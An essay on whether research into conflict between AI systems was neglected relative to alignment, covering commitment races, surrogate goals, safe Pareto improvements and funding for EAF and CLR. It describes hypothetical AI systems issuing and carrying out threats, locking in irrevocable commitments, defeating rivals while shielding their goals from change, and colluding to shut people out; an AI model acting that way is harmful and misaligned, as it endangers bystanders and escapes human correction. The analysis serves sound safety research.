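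Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while he was at FRI, and Tobias Baumann first published the idea in 2017. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In 2020 Clifton still called it a "little-discussed proposal". This is fairly good evidence of neglect, because Oesterheld, Baumann and Yudkowsky already worried about the worst AI outcomes, and the much larger fields of machine learning and automated negotiation had not taken up the idea.

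### Commitment races and rival ideas of fairness

In his 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo described a danger that arises when agents gain by committing early. He compared it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

The earlier example of two AI systems dividing a resource worth 100 works the same way. If one system learns that the other has committed to demanding 70 before making its own commitment, it does best to accept, so each has an incentive to commit first. If checking for a commitment takes a day and both commit on the same morning, neither learns of the other's commitment in time, and they fight.

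Kokotajlo meant "before" to cover more than clock time, because a system that correctly predicts the other's commitment is in the same weak position as one that has seen it. So a system can gain by committing before it has thought much about the other side, but that is also when it is most likely to make a foolish commitment.

This can end badly even if neither system is greedy. In Kokotajlo's second example, two AI systems each decide to punish bullies but define bullying differently. Game theorists have several rules for a fair split. The Nash solution chooses the split with the largest product of the two parties' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

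Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A can use all of them but B can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of the most it could use, or about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A treats B's demand for 50 as bullying, and B treats A's demand for 67 the same way. Each then punishes the other for breaking a rule the other never accepted.

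Clifton suggested that agents could commit to a reasonable split and carry out threats only against those who reject it. He called this brittle because it fails if the two sides calculate the split differently. His own experiments faced the same difficulty. In a 2020 working paper listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton and Maxime Riché trained agents to maximize an agreed measure of welfare and to punish any partner that departed from it. The agents cooperated with copies of themselves in two social dilemmas, but copies share the same measure of welfare. A year later, both men helped write the paper *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

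Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI systems could make rash commitments in a commitment race despite their intelligence, because the pressure to commit acts on them early, before they are as wise as they will later become. He also thought threats are fairly rare among people partly because people cannot bind themselves at will, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. He was not certain the problem was serious, but he would not have been surprised if solving bargaining turned out to be "even more important than value alignment".

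Kokotajlo traced the problem back to at least 2009 and thought it deserved a lot more thought than it had received. Clifton's list of gaps supports this view, though he was choosing topics for his own organization and had an incentive to find gaps. Others were also starting to work on the wider subject. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a broad research program that included tools to help people cooperate, appeared in December 2020, but its first draft dates from August 2019, five months before CLR published its agenda.

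### Multi-agent research in 2025 and 2026

Research on automated negotiation has continued separately. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 competition concentrated on agents that negotiate several deals, and on supply chains in which an agent negotiates with several others at once. These bargaining problems matter commercially, but they don't include extortion.

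Research on program equilibrium comes closer to the agenda's first gap. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026) builds on Critch's proof-based programs. It also points out that when programs can read each other's code, cooperation becomes an equilibrium but mutual defection remains one too, so transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Neither of these two works is mainly about threats, though two works are too few to show how the whole field divides its attention.

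The work that most directly addresses threats and incompatible demands still comes largely from CLR and people connected to it. It concerns safe Pareto improvements, which DiGiovanni studies. These are changes in bargaining that benefit every party, whatever strategies the parties started with. Surrogate goals are one example. Another is an agreement to make the same demands as before but accept the result of a simulated war if the talks fail. The main advantage of safe Pareto improvements over the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions is that the parties do not have to agree on what is fair.

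The theory has advanced since 2020. In a 2025 paper, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé study programs that can renegotiate if their first demands are incompatible. They prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player will want to use such a program. Each is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. In the example where both systems demand 70, they would get at least 30 each, instead of the 10 they would get from a fight. The paper also proves that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this minimum payoff.

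DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes several unsolved problems. If failed talks do less damage, each side may demand more, much as insured people may take more risks, and the other side may then refuse to take part. One possible condition is that an agent must make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. An agent could still meet this condition by demanding 60 per cent in both cases, even if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known from the start that its counterpart would not join. The parties may also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which brings back the original bargaining problem.

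Some safety rules designed for a single AI system could make these schemes harder to use when there are several. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who, to prevent misalignment, forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed the people who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.

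The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely, and published the agenda in April, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). CLR plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out such agreements. The idea of safe Pareto improvements has also spread a little beyond CLR. In March the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) featured a seminar on it by a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin who had been a summer fellow at CLR.

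Even the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now divides its research between bargaining and the personas of language models. Of the 15 items from 2026 on its research page, nine are about personas and six about safe Pareto improvements. CLR calls safe Pareto improvements "very neglected", with the equivalent of about two and a half people working on them full-time. This may matter less than it seems to, since DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any help. He argues for working on them now because people or early AI systems might rule them out by mistake, and because the conflicts they could prevent would be very large.

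## How the money compared

In 2019 donors in effective altruism gave about $40 million to reduce risks from AI. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) spent about $300,000 that year on research into conflict between AI systems. The $40 million is a rough published estimate and the $300,000 is a reconstruction. By these figures, the ratio of funding was about 130:1, compared with about 10:1 for researchers. EAF still ended the year with $600,000 in its grant fund that it had not managed to give away.

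### What EAF's figures cover

The Effective Altruism Foundation's (EAF's) budgets mostly cover the whole organization, so they only give an upper limit for what it planned to spend on conflict research. The 2018 budget is more useful because it is split by project. EAF planned to spend 953,679 Swiss francs that year, when a franc was worth about a dollar. FRI's share was 318,188 francs, or a third. The rest was for fundraising, community building and a separately funded project on wild animal suffering. FRI gave between a twelfth and a half of its time to conflict, depending on what counts as conflict research, so it probably spent between $27,000 and $160,000 on the subject.

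For 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation budgeted $925,000 for 12 posts, or about $77,000 each. At that price, the three to five posts that probably went to conflict research would have cost about $230,000 to $385,000, including a share of the overheads.

The Center on Long-Term Risk had a slightly larger budget for 2020, $994,000, but it covered only 7.4 staff positions. Each position now cost about $134,000, because the organization had lost its free office space and moved from Berlin to London. If half to three quarters of the budget went to work on conflict between AI systems, that work received about $500,000 to $750,000. Spending on conflict may therefore have doubled in a year, while the planned number of researchers hardly changed.

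Actual spending was higher than these budgets, at about $1.4 million in 2019 and $1.1 million in 2020. Exchange rates, travel and the move to London explain part of the difference in 2019, and the totals may also include grants.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) made those grants through its fund for reducing s-risks. When the fund launched in November 2018, it held $68,638 and expected to allocate between $400,000 and $1.5 million in its first year. In 2019 it made six grants totaling $221,306, a little over half the low end of that range. Not all of this money was for conflict research, and the fund put the theory and history of conflict only in its second tier of priorities.

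Before the 2019 round, the fund had made two main grants. It gave $26,000 to the research group Rethink Priorities to survey people's views on population ethics. It gave $27,450 to Daniel Kokotajlo to free him from teaching while he wrote a dissertation on AI and decision theory, including how AI systems might coordinate. Only Kokotajlo's grant was closely related to conflict. If the same share of the money in the six 2019 grants went to conflict, the amount was about $114,000, but two earlier grants are too few to make this estimate reliable.

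The largest published grant to EAF came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was then the biggest funder of AI safety work. It gave EAF $1 million over two years for general operations and some of its research, and CLR also lists grantmaking as a purpose. Some of this money is therefore already in the budgets, and some may be in the fund, so adding the $1 million to either could count some of it twice. At $500,000 a year, the grant could have covered half of the 2020 budget.

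### Tallies of spending on AI safety

The best tally for the early years is AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which adds up the budgets of organizations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. These organizations spent $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The total was $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had some program on AI safety. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million.

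80,000 Hours also put annual spending at roughly $10 million for AI safety research and $1 billion for preventing extreme pandemics. By that comparison, alignment itself was very short of money.

The $40 million figure for 2019 comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). It is about a tenth of the $416 million that donors in the movement gave to all causes. The author averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because many covered three years or more. He added a guess for other donors and warned that all the figures were extremely rough.

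Spending on AI safety probably grew less than fourfold in the two years after 2017. AI Impacts tried to count money when organizations spent it, whereas 80,000 Hours counted grants. Its $40 million also covers all work on risks from AI, including policy. For example, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with about $55 million from Open Philanthropy. If 80,000 Hours counted that grant under AI, it accounts for about $18 million of the $40 million.

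The $40 million probably paid for more than technical research. Split among 50 technical AI safety researchers, it would be $800,000 each, which is far too much for salaries and office space at nonprofits. Split among 180, the generous count, it would be about $220,000 each. Either much of the money went to other things or there were many more than 50 researchers, and probably both.

There seems to be no separate tally for 2018. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated 2020 spending on reducing risks from AI at $10 million to $50 million.

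### The ratio from year to year

There also seems to be no FRI budget for 2016 or 2017. If FRI spent as much in each of those years as it planned to spend in 2018, AI safety received about 21 times that amount in 2016 and 33 times in 2017. The ratio to conflict research alone would have been higher. The table uses the 2017 and 2019 tallies as the low and high figures for 2018 and leaves out grants from EAF's fund.

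| Year | AI safety | Whole EAF or CLR budget | Ratio | Conflict research (reconstructed) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $10.5m–$40m | $0.95m | 11:1 to 42:1 | $0.03m–$0.16m | 66:1 to 1,500:1 |
| 2019 | $40m | $0.93m | 43:1 | $0.23m–$0.39m | 104:1 to 173:1 |
| 2020 | $10m–$50m | $0.99m | 10:1 to 50:1 | $0.50m–$0.75m | 13:1 to 100:1 |

The 2019 figures are the most reliable. The range for 2018 is too wide to be very useful, and the apparent fall in 2020 comes from using London prices and the low end of Ord's range. The next table starts from the 2019 figures, with four posts at EAF's average cost, and changes one choice at a time.

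| Choice | AI safety | Conflict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40m | $0.31m | 130:1 |
| All six grants from EAF's fund count as conflict research | $40m | $0.53m | 76:1 |
| EAF's whole budget counts as conflict research | $40m | $0.93m | 43:1 |
| The Georgetown grant comes out | $22m | $0.31m | 70:1 |
| 20 safety researchers at AI laboratories come in | $46m | $0.31m | 149:1 |
| 25 researchers with other motives count under conflict, at $100,000 each | $40m | $2.8m | 14:1 |
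| The same 25 researchers cost $300,000 each | $40m | $7.8m | 5:1 |

The $300,000 is AI Impacts' assumed cost per laboratory researcher, including computing and overheads. The figure of 20 researchers comes from the 2022 headcount, which listed ten each at DeepMind and OpenAI, so it is probably too high for 2019. Even so, including their salaries raises the ratio by only 15 per cent. Laboratory pay also makes money a worse measure of effort, because a researcher who moved from a poorly funded nonprofit to OpenAI could cost about ten times as much without doing more research.

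How academic grants are counted mostly affects which year the money is assigned to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, awarded a round of AI safety grants in 2015, mainly to academics. AI Impacts assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. Counting the full amount when it was awarded would raise the total for 2015 and lower the totals for 2016 and 2017.

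The tally also leaves out ordinary academic research on subjects such as checking that software does what it should. Including it would raise the AI safety total by an unknown amount. But by the same standard, academic and laboratory research on cooperation between AI agents belongs on the conflict side, as in the last two rows of the table. The figure of 25 people is a guess, but the effect is so large that a rough guess is enough. Very little money went to conflict research motivated by the fear of catastrophe, while companies and universities probably spent several million dollars a year on the wider subject.

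### The unspent $600,000

The fund's balance was $600,000 in mid-December 2019. If it had made no grants beyond the six, it had taken in about $750,000 since its launch, and EAF had given away just over a quarter of what it had. The remainder would have paid for about 16 more grants of the same average size, or for nearly eight posts at EAF's 2019 costs, more than its entire conflict research that year.

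The Center on Long-Term Risk attributed the fund's balance partly to its failure to hire a grantmaking analyst. It had made two job offers that year, one for the analyst role and one for a role in operations. One candidate declined, and the other appointment didn't work out in the first few months. The fund's three managers also had other work. They could not easily ask outsiders to evaluate proposals, because they thought no senior academics could judge a proposal by its expected effect on s-risks.

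If a shortage of staff was the main problem, EAF may have missed good researchers who needed money. Another donation to the fund would then have achieved little until someone had time to spend it, while a capable grantmaker would have helped a great deal.

The fund may instead have had too few suitable researchers to support. In that case, even a much larger grantmaking team would have struggled, and another researcher would have helped far more than another donor. CLR's decision in 2020 to prioritize its own research on bargaining over further grants fits this explanation better. But a group with too few people searching for researchers will also tend to conclude that there are none to find.

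The balance may also look worse than it was, because many people donate in December and some of the money could have arrived only weeks earlier.

On any of these explanations, the fund itself does not seem to have been short of money at the end of 2019. The logarithmic rule would be misleading here. Donors gave 181 times as much to AI safety that year as the fund gave out, so under the rule a dollar given to the fund would do 181 times as much good as a dollar given to AI safety, if the two problems were otherwise alike. But this assumes that the fund could use the new dollar at once, when it already had $600,000 unspent. CLR likewise advised donors interested in the fund to support the organization instead, because the fund had "a limited capacity to absorb further funding".

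Alignment was not obviously short of willing donors either, since Open Philanthropy was advising a couple with more than $15 billion to give to various causes. 80,000 Hours estimated that the whole movement's money was worth about twice as much as its members' labor, though the labor estimate could have been wrong by a factor of ten. The small number of people working on conflict is therefore better evidence of neglect than the small amount of money spent on it.

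### Advice from an organization that needed donations

Money had been tighter two years earlier. In its fundraiser for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) reported having raised €159,000, 53 per cent of its minimum target, and extended the deadline by ten days. But FRI had the smallest funding gap of EAF's projects and 16 months of reserves, compared with 11 for fundraising and community building.

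By December 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was telling donors who were undecided between causes or organizations that its improved finances were "a reason to donate elsewhere this year". An organization that calls its own subject neglected has a financial interest in being believed, but advising these donors to give elsewhere is some evidence that EAF was being straightforward with them.

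But this advice didn't cost EAF much. It already had 18 months of reserves, and the same post asked for another $400,000 to extend them to 24 months. The post also told people with suffering-focused views who wanted to improve the long-term future that EAF was their best bet. These donors were the most likely to give, and the claim of neglect mattered most to them. EAF had a reason to keep asking, since very few donors provided 80 per cent of its money.

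EAF's fundraising for other charities is stronger evidence of good faith. In 2018 it raised about $5.2 million from professional poker players, of which about $1.75 million (34 per cent) went to charities concerned with the long-term future. That is at least ten times what EAF probably spent on conflict research that year. Some of the donors might never have given to a group with EAF's priorities, but an organization that exaggerated how neglected its field was to raise money for itself would be unlikely to raise so much for others.

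When the EAF Fund launched, one commenter thought that its name told donors too little, and that poker players might give because they knew the staff and not because they cared about s-risks. A manager replied that EAF always explained the fund's purpose, and that it had rejected the name "S-risk Fund" partly because raising money from people new to the idea would be harder under that name. The three managers were an EAF director, a member of EAF's research staff and an adviser to FRI. So people from the same small organization judged which work was neglected, raised money for it and chose who received it. This is hard to avoid in a tiny field, but it meant that few outsiders checked their judgment.

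The Open Philanthropy grant gave EAF another incentive to work on conflict between AI systems, whether or not the subject was neglected. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work, which it considered speculative and potentially counterproductive if EAF communicated it carelessly. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF to emphasize aims that people with different values share, and nearly everyone would like to avoid conflict between AI systems. But the grant can't explain why EAF first chose the subject, because EAF was already describing conflict as its particular focus in 2018 and didn't report the grant until a year later.

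Open Philanthropy classed the grant as support for the effective altruism community, so it is weak evidence that the foundation thought conflict research needed money. In 2019 Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $2.65 million under the heading of risks from AI. It later gave MIRI another $7.7 million.

### Funding since 2021

The largest single commitment to the wider subject came in May 2021, when the Cooperative AI Foundation announced that it would start with $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. This was about 15 times CLR's 2020 budget. The money is for research on cooperation in general, including between people and machines, so only part of it counts as work on catastrophic conflict.

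In September 2021 the same funder committed $3 million to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. The Cooperative AI Foundation also made its first major grant, of $500,000, to the laboratory, according to the foundation's *Announcements* page.

This money came largely from the same circle of people. The founders of the Swiss nonprofit, now called Macroscopic Ventures, include Jonas Vollmer, a former co-director of EAF, and David Althaus, who had co-written the 2016 essay on s-risks. Clifton is a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation and a grantmaker at Macroscopic. The $15 million made the subject much less short of money, but because of these ties it isn't evidence that outsiders had come to share CLR's priorities. The foundation's own test of neglect is whether someone would probably do the work anyway, so a subject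 with few researchers could fail it if companies were about to take it up.

Companies have since begun to fund some of this work. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced, with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British government agency and others, up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, so the full $10 million would pay for ten projects at the larger size.

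Funding for AI safety as a whole has grown much faster. The main funders gave about $550 million in 2025, including some $400 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). By summer 2026, they expected to give about $1.8 billion that year. That estimate counts some money twice, because some funders give through others, and it includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose program also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity. It leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

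According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, Macroscopic gave about $30 million in 2025 for work on conflict, malicious uses of AI and the welfare of AI systems. If all of it had gone to conflict, AI safety as a whole would have received about 18 times as much as conflict. If conflict received a third of it, AI safety received about 55 times as much. Neither figure counts any conflict research that other funders supported.

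## Whether neglect was a good reason to choose conflict over alignment

FRI, EAF and CLR never set out a full argument that the small number of people working on conflict was a reason to choose it over alignment. The following reconstruction combines their remarks about neglect with the reasoning effective altruists usually use to compare problems.

1. Far fewer people work on conflict between AI systems than on alignment.
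2. So easier gains remain in research on conflict.
3. The shortage of people does not show that the research is unproductive.
4. Nobody else, including future AI systems, will do the research in time.
5. Conflict matters enough for those gains to be worth more than the gains from alignment.

If all of this is true, an extra researcher does more good by studying conflict than alignment. Althaus and Gloor argued in 2016 that easy opportunities remained and that bias kept people away, but they were writing about suffering risks as a whole, not conflict in particular.

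### Fewer people, depending on the comparison

By the strict count, about ten researchers worked on alignment in 2020 for every one who worked on conflict. Andrew Critch, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the Mila institute in Montreal, were outside the suffering-risk organizations but also thought that safety research concentrated heavily on one kind of problem. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they sorted research by how many people and how many AI systems it involved. In the simplest case, single/single delegation, one person or institution hands a task to one AI system. They wrote that much of the technical work cited as relevant to catastrophic risks dealt mainly with this case, but they gave no count.

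In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) rated areas of AI research by how much contributing to them might reduce the risk of catastrophes at least as bad as human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Seven of his ten areas appear below, with all scores out of ten.

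| Area | Subject | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Learning what people want, in a form an AI system can act on | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents that interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | Theory of agents, including decision theory and game theory | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
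| Side-effect minimization | Stopping AI systems from doing unintended harm | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | Making the reasoning of AI systems understandable | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Holding AI systems and their developers to account | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch gave preference learning, a central part of alignment, a neglect score of 1 for 2020, which is about as close as anyone in this debate came to calling alignment crowded. He explained that advertisers had always needed to know what people want and would keep paying for the research. But alignment researchers also worked on interpretability and agent foundations, which he scored 6 and 8, and he thought MIRI's small staff produced about half of the world's progress in agent foundations. Experiments with agents in social dilemmas, such as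 DeepMind's, belong to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which he scored 4. Someone who left agent foundations to train agents on social dilemmas would therefore have moved into a more crowded field, according to his scores.

However, much multi-agent research has little to do with conflict. Critch was most interested in agents that can communicate and that developers train separately for competing goals, because these best resemble the AI systems different institutions would deploy. Research on such agents is only part of the field, and research on threats is a much smaller part. The claim that few people worked on conflict therefore holds for threats and incompatible demands, but whether it holds for cooperation in general depends on which part of alignment cooperation is compared with.

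### Gains that others would make anyway

DiGiovanni accepts the usual argument that easier gains remain in a neglected field, but he adds that a goal is less neglected than it looks if work done for other reasons also serves it. He gives the example of reducing political polarization, which may reduce s-risks but which many people already work on to make governments function better.

Conflict between AI systems may be a similar case. In a later debate about priorities, one participant argued that ways of reducing conflict between people tend to work for AI systems too. If so, people who design treaties and study diplomacy are already doing some of the work. Critch and Krueger likewise thought that many of the 29 research directions they described would attract researchers for reasons unrelated to preventing extinction.

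How much crowding matters depends on whether a newcomer can tell which results others will reach. Suppose ten useful results are within easy reach and others will soon find eight of them. A newcomer who picks one at random has an 80 per cent chance of duplicating work, so their work is worth, on average, a fifth of what it would be if no one else were in the field, but a newcomer who can recognize the two results that others will miss loses nothing. In 2020, others would probably have missed surrogate goals but found better ways of teaching agents to play tit-for-tat. DiGiovanni thinks there are opportunities to reduce s-risks that people with other goals seem unlikely to take. Clifton gave up some of this advantage by choosing topics that others would also value.

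Research done for other reasons may also be a poor substitute. Critch scored multi-agent reinforcement learning low on helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mostly to deploy fleets of fast machines that might endanger people. He saw the most promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate, since this could prevent destructive conflicts in which people are bystanders. But the same research could make machines so good at cooperating with each other that they shut people out. A company with commercial reasons for making its machines cooperate has less incentive to guard against this than a researcher trying to prevent a catastrophe.

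Alignment work also overlaps with what companies would do anyway, because they want AI systems that do what customers ask. Critch thought this incentive was so strong that further work on preference learning hardly helped. Some readers of his post disagreed, and one suspected that companies would settle for alignment good enough to pass a product review and avoid immediate lawsuits but not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. If Critch was right, most gains in alignment would come without altruists, which makes the case for studying conflict stronger than the headcounts suggest. But companies might solve only the easy part, as his critic suspected, and leave the part that matters most to a small number of people.

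### Why so few people had joined

A field may be small because people have looked at it and found little they could do. The way research on s-risks began gives some reason to suspect this. One of the early researchers later explained that altruistic research usually starts from a known problem and looks for a way to fix it, but he and his colleagues had started from the outcomes that would be worst by their own values and then looked for ways those outcomes might come about. This approach doesn't favor problems that anyone can solve. He also saw a danger of confirmation bias, because people who search for reasons to expect a disaster may become too confident that it is likely. The work also required predictions about a world drastically changed by advanced AI, far beyond anything forecasting research had tested.

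DiGiovanni discusses a version of this worry called cluelessness: the probability of an s-risk may depend on so many unknown factors that nobody can tell which actions reduce it. He replies that some states of the world may last for a very long time once they begin. For example, an AI system could create such a state by defeating its rivals and then protecting its goals from change. If people can foresee what makes a worse lasting state less likely, they do not have to predict everything that happens afterwards.

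This reply works fairly well for research on conflict, because an irrevocable commitment also fixes something early that matters much later. But it only reduces how far ahead researchers must predict. They still have to know which goals or commitments would lead to disaster, and DiGiovanni accepts that it may be very hard to identify the states most prone to s-risks.

Rohin Shah's review of CLR's agenda in the *Alignment Newsletter* helps explain why an informed outsider might choose not to work on it. Shah agreed that the agenda dealt with neglected problems, and he thought it made sense for people who believe that s-risks far outweigh the risk of extinction. But if s-risks are worse than extinction, though not overwhelmingly so, he expected other technical safety research to do more good. He thought an AI system that simply does not care about people was a more likely failure, and one that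 technical work could address more easily.

If most safety researchers reasoned like Shah, they stayed out of conflict research partly because of their values. People who put far more weight on suffering then have less reason to be discouraged by their absence. Shah's remark about technical work is less encouraging, because tractability matters on any moral view. Still, he qualified it with "to me at least" and was comparing two problems, not calling conflict hopeless.

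The field may also have lacked people with the right skills. The early s-risk researcher thought that the most promising ways to reduce s-risks from AI required an understanding of how advanced systems are built and trained, which his community had not specialized in. He urged alignment researchers to look out for opportunities to reduce these risks. If he was right, slow progress on conflict is weak evidence of what a machine learning researcher could have achieved there, though a newcomer with the same background as the people already in the field had less reason to be encouraged.

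### Leaving the problem to aligned AI systems

If people neglect conflict but succeed at alignment, the resulting AI systems would want what their makers want and might bargain far better than any diplomat. They would have good reason to avoid a fight that leaves both sides worse off. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes one reason for such optimism, which is that advanced systems may be much better than people at making credible commitments and revealing private information, for instance by letting their counterparts inspect copies of them. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.) If this is right, alignment is the obstacle that matters, and research on bargaining in 2020 was premature.

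Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argued that people could not safely leave it to AI systems to prevent conflict. He compared the problem to the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments came close to a nuclear war that both would have considered a catastrophe. He thought even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been certain of avoiding war, because some obstacles to agreement have little to do with skill.

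One obstacle is disagreement over what counts as a fair deal. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 17 more units than the Nash solution does, and B about 17 fewer. Two very intelligent systems could try to agree on one of these rules, but they would face the same dispute because the rule determines the split. If they look for a principle to choose between the rules, each has reason to prefer the principle that leads to its own favored split, a regress Torges called "incompatibility problems all the way down".

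Systems may also start from different beliefs about each other. If one thinks its threat is credible and the other thinks it is a bluff, they can end up fighting even though each acts sensibly on its own beliefs. Many starting beliefs are reasonable, and in machine learning they could depend on accidents, such as the random numbers used to start training. More intelligent systems could still disagree, because what each has seen of the other may fit several theories of how the other would act in a crisis.

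Torges expected these mismatches mainly between systems that different developers had built independently. As a human parallel, he cited experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. There was also some evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less with each other, but Torges considered it weak because distrust of strangers could explain it equally well.

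He accepted that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to agree on a rule through discussion, but he saw no guarantee that training would make them that reasonable. The argument about fairness therefore shows that superior bargaining skill could fail, but not how often it would.

The reply about timing is stronger, because a system that commits itself rashly in a commitment race remains bound even if it later becomes wiser. The Center on Long-Term Risk still worries that several parties could lock in incompatible demands. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni added that early competition could make it risky for a system to adopt the tools that would later help it avoid conflict. People might also choose a design that can never use those tools properly.

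Yet Clifton and his co-authors accepted much of the objection. They thought aligned AI assistants might do research on conflict drastically faster than people, so they recommended putting off questions that could wait. They prioritized work that would help people use such assistants, including a manual on how to keep AI systems from making catastrophic bargaining decisions. The Center on Long-Term Risk now plans to delegate open conceptual questions about safe Pareto improvements to AI assistants as they become more capable.

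Critch was less willing to wait. He called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions about group decisions to future AI systems, because people would be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable. His argument supports doing enough early research to judge those answers, which may take much less research than finding them.

Alignment research might also be delegated to AI assistants. Under the logarithmic rule, if five people work on conflict and 50 on alignment, conflict has a tenfold advantage, provided the two problems are otherwise alike. If AI assistants would later redo 80 per cent of today's conflict research before anyone needed it, but none of today's alignment research, the advantage falls to twofold. If they would redo 80 per cent of both, it stays at tenfold. Alignment is probably harder to delegate, because people need some of it before they can trust the assistants.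 The objection therefore weakens the case for conflict, but by less than it would if no alignment research could be delegated.

### Leaving the problem to developers and later researchers

AI developers might also prevent conflict by making their systems compatible or by building a single system together. Torges thought developers were better placed to do this than the AI systems they would build, partly because developers know less. Two companies that can't tell which arrangement would favor them have little to quarrel about and a strong shared interest in avoiding war. Two superintelligent systems would have more to quarrel about, because they would know exactly what each stood to lose from an arrangement.

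Torges tested this optimism with a simple model of two developers who want compatible systems but prefer different arrangements. If one is clearly ahead and chooses first, the other does best to follow. If they are in a close race and choose at the same time, they may choose incompatible arrangements. If the game repeats, each may hold out for its favorite. So even developers who know about the problem may fail to solve it. Developers who do not know about it might still solve it, either by adjusting early systems that interact badly or because their systems happen to be alike, but he thought this less likely.

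Even without solving bargaining in theory, early research could prevent a conflict between AI systems if it made developers aware of the problem and this led them to coordinate before a close race began. The case for working on this neglected problem therefore rests partly on the value of persuading people, which need not take many researchers.

The work could also get done because the field grows. Critch scored multi-agent reinforcement learning 4 out of 10 for neglect in 2020 and expected the score to fall to 0 by 2030, because the research helps train more capable systems. He did not expect researchers in the field to pay more attention to the public good unless someone persuaded them to. He forecast an equally large drop for interpretability, from 6 to 2, so future growth was not a reason to prefer alignment as a whole.

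### How much conflict has to matter

Several moderate doubts can together remove most of the advantage that conflict research gains from having fewer researchers. Suppose that others would make half of the gains in conflict research anyway, that there is an even chance the remaining work is useless, and that AI assistants would redo half of any useful work in time. If none of this applied to alignment, a tenfold advantage would shrink to 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The choice would then depend almost entirely on how much each problem matters.

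The choice depends heavily on moral views. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a year of alignment research lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by ten in a million, and a year of conflict research lowers the chance that someone carries out a threat to cause vast suffering by one in a million. Conflict research is then the better choice only for people who consider the carried-out threat more than ten times as bad as extinction. If ten times as many people already worked on conflict, an extra year would achieve a tenth as much, and the threshold would rise to 100 times as bad.

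| How bad the carried-out threat is, compared with extinction | Better choice if few people work on conflict | Better choice if ten times as many do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as bad | Alignment | Alignment |
| 30 times as bad | Conflict | Alignment |
| 1,000 times as bad | Conflict | Conflict |

Neglect changes the decision only in the middle row. Shah similarly thought the agenda suited people whose main concern is s-risks, but doubted that it was the best choice for others.

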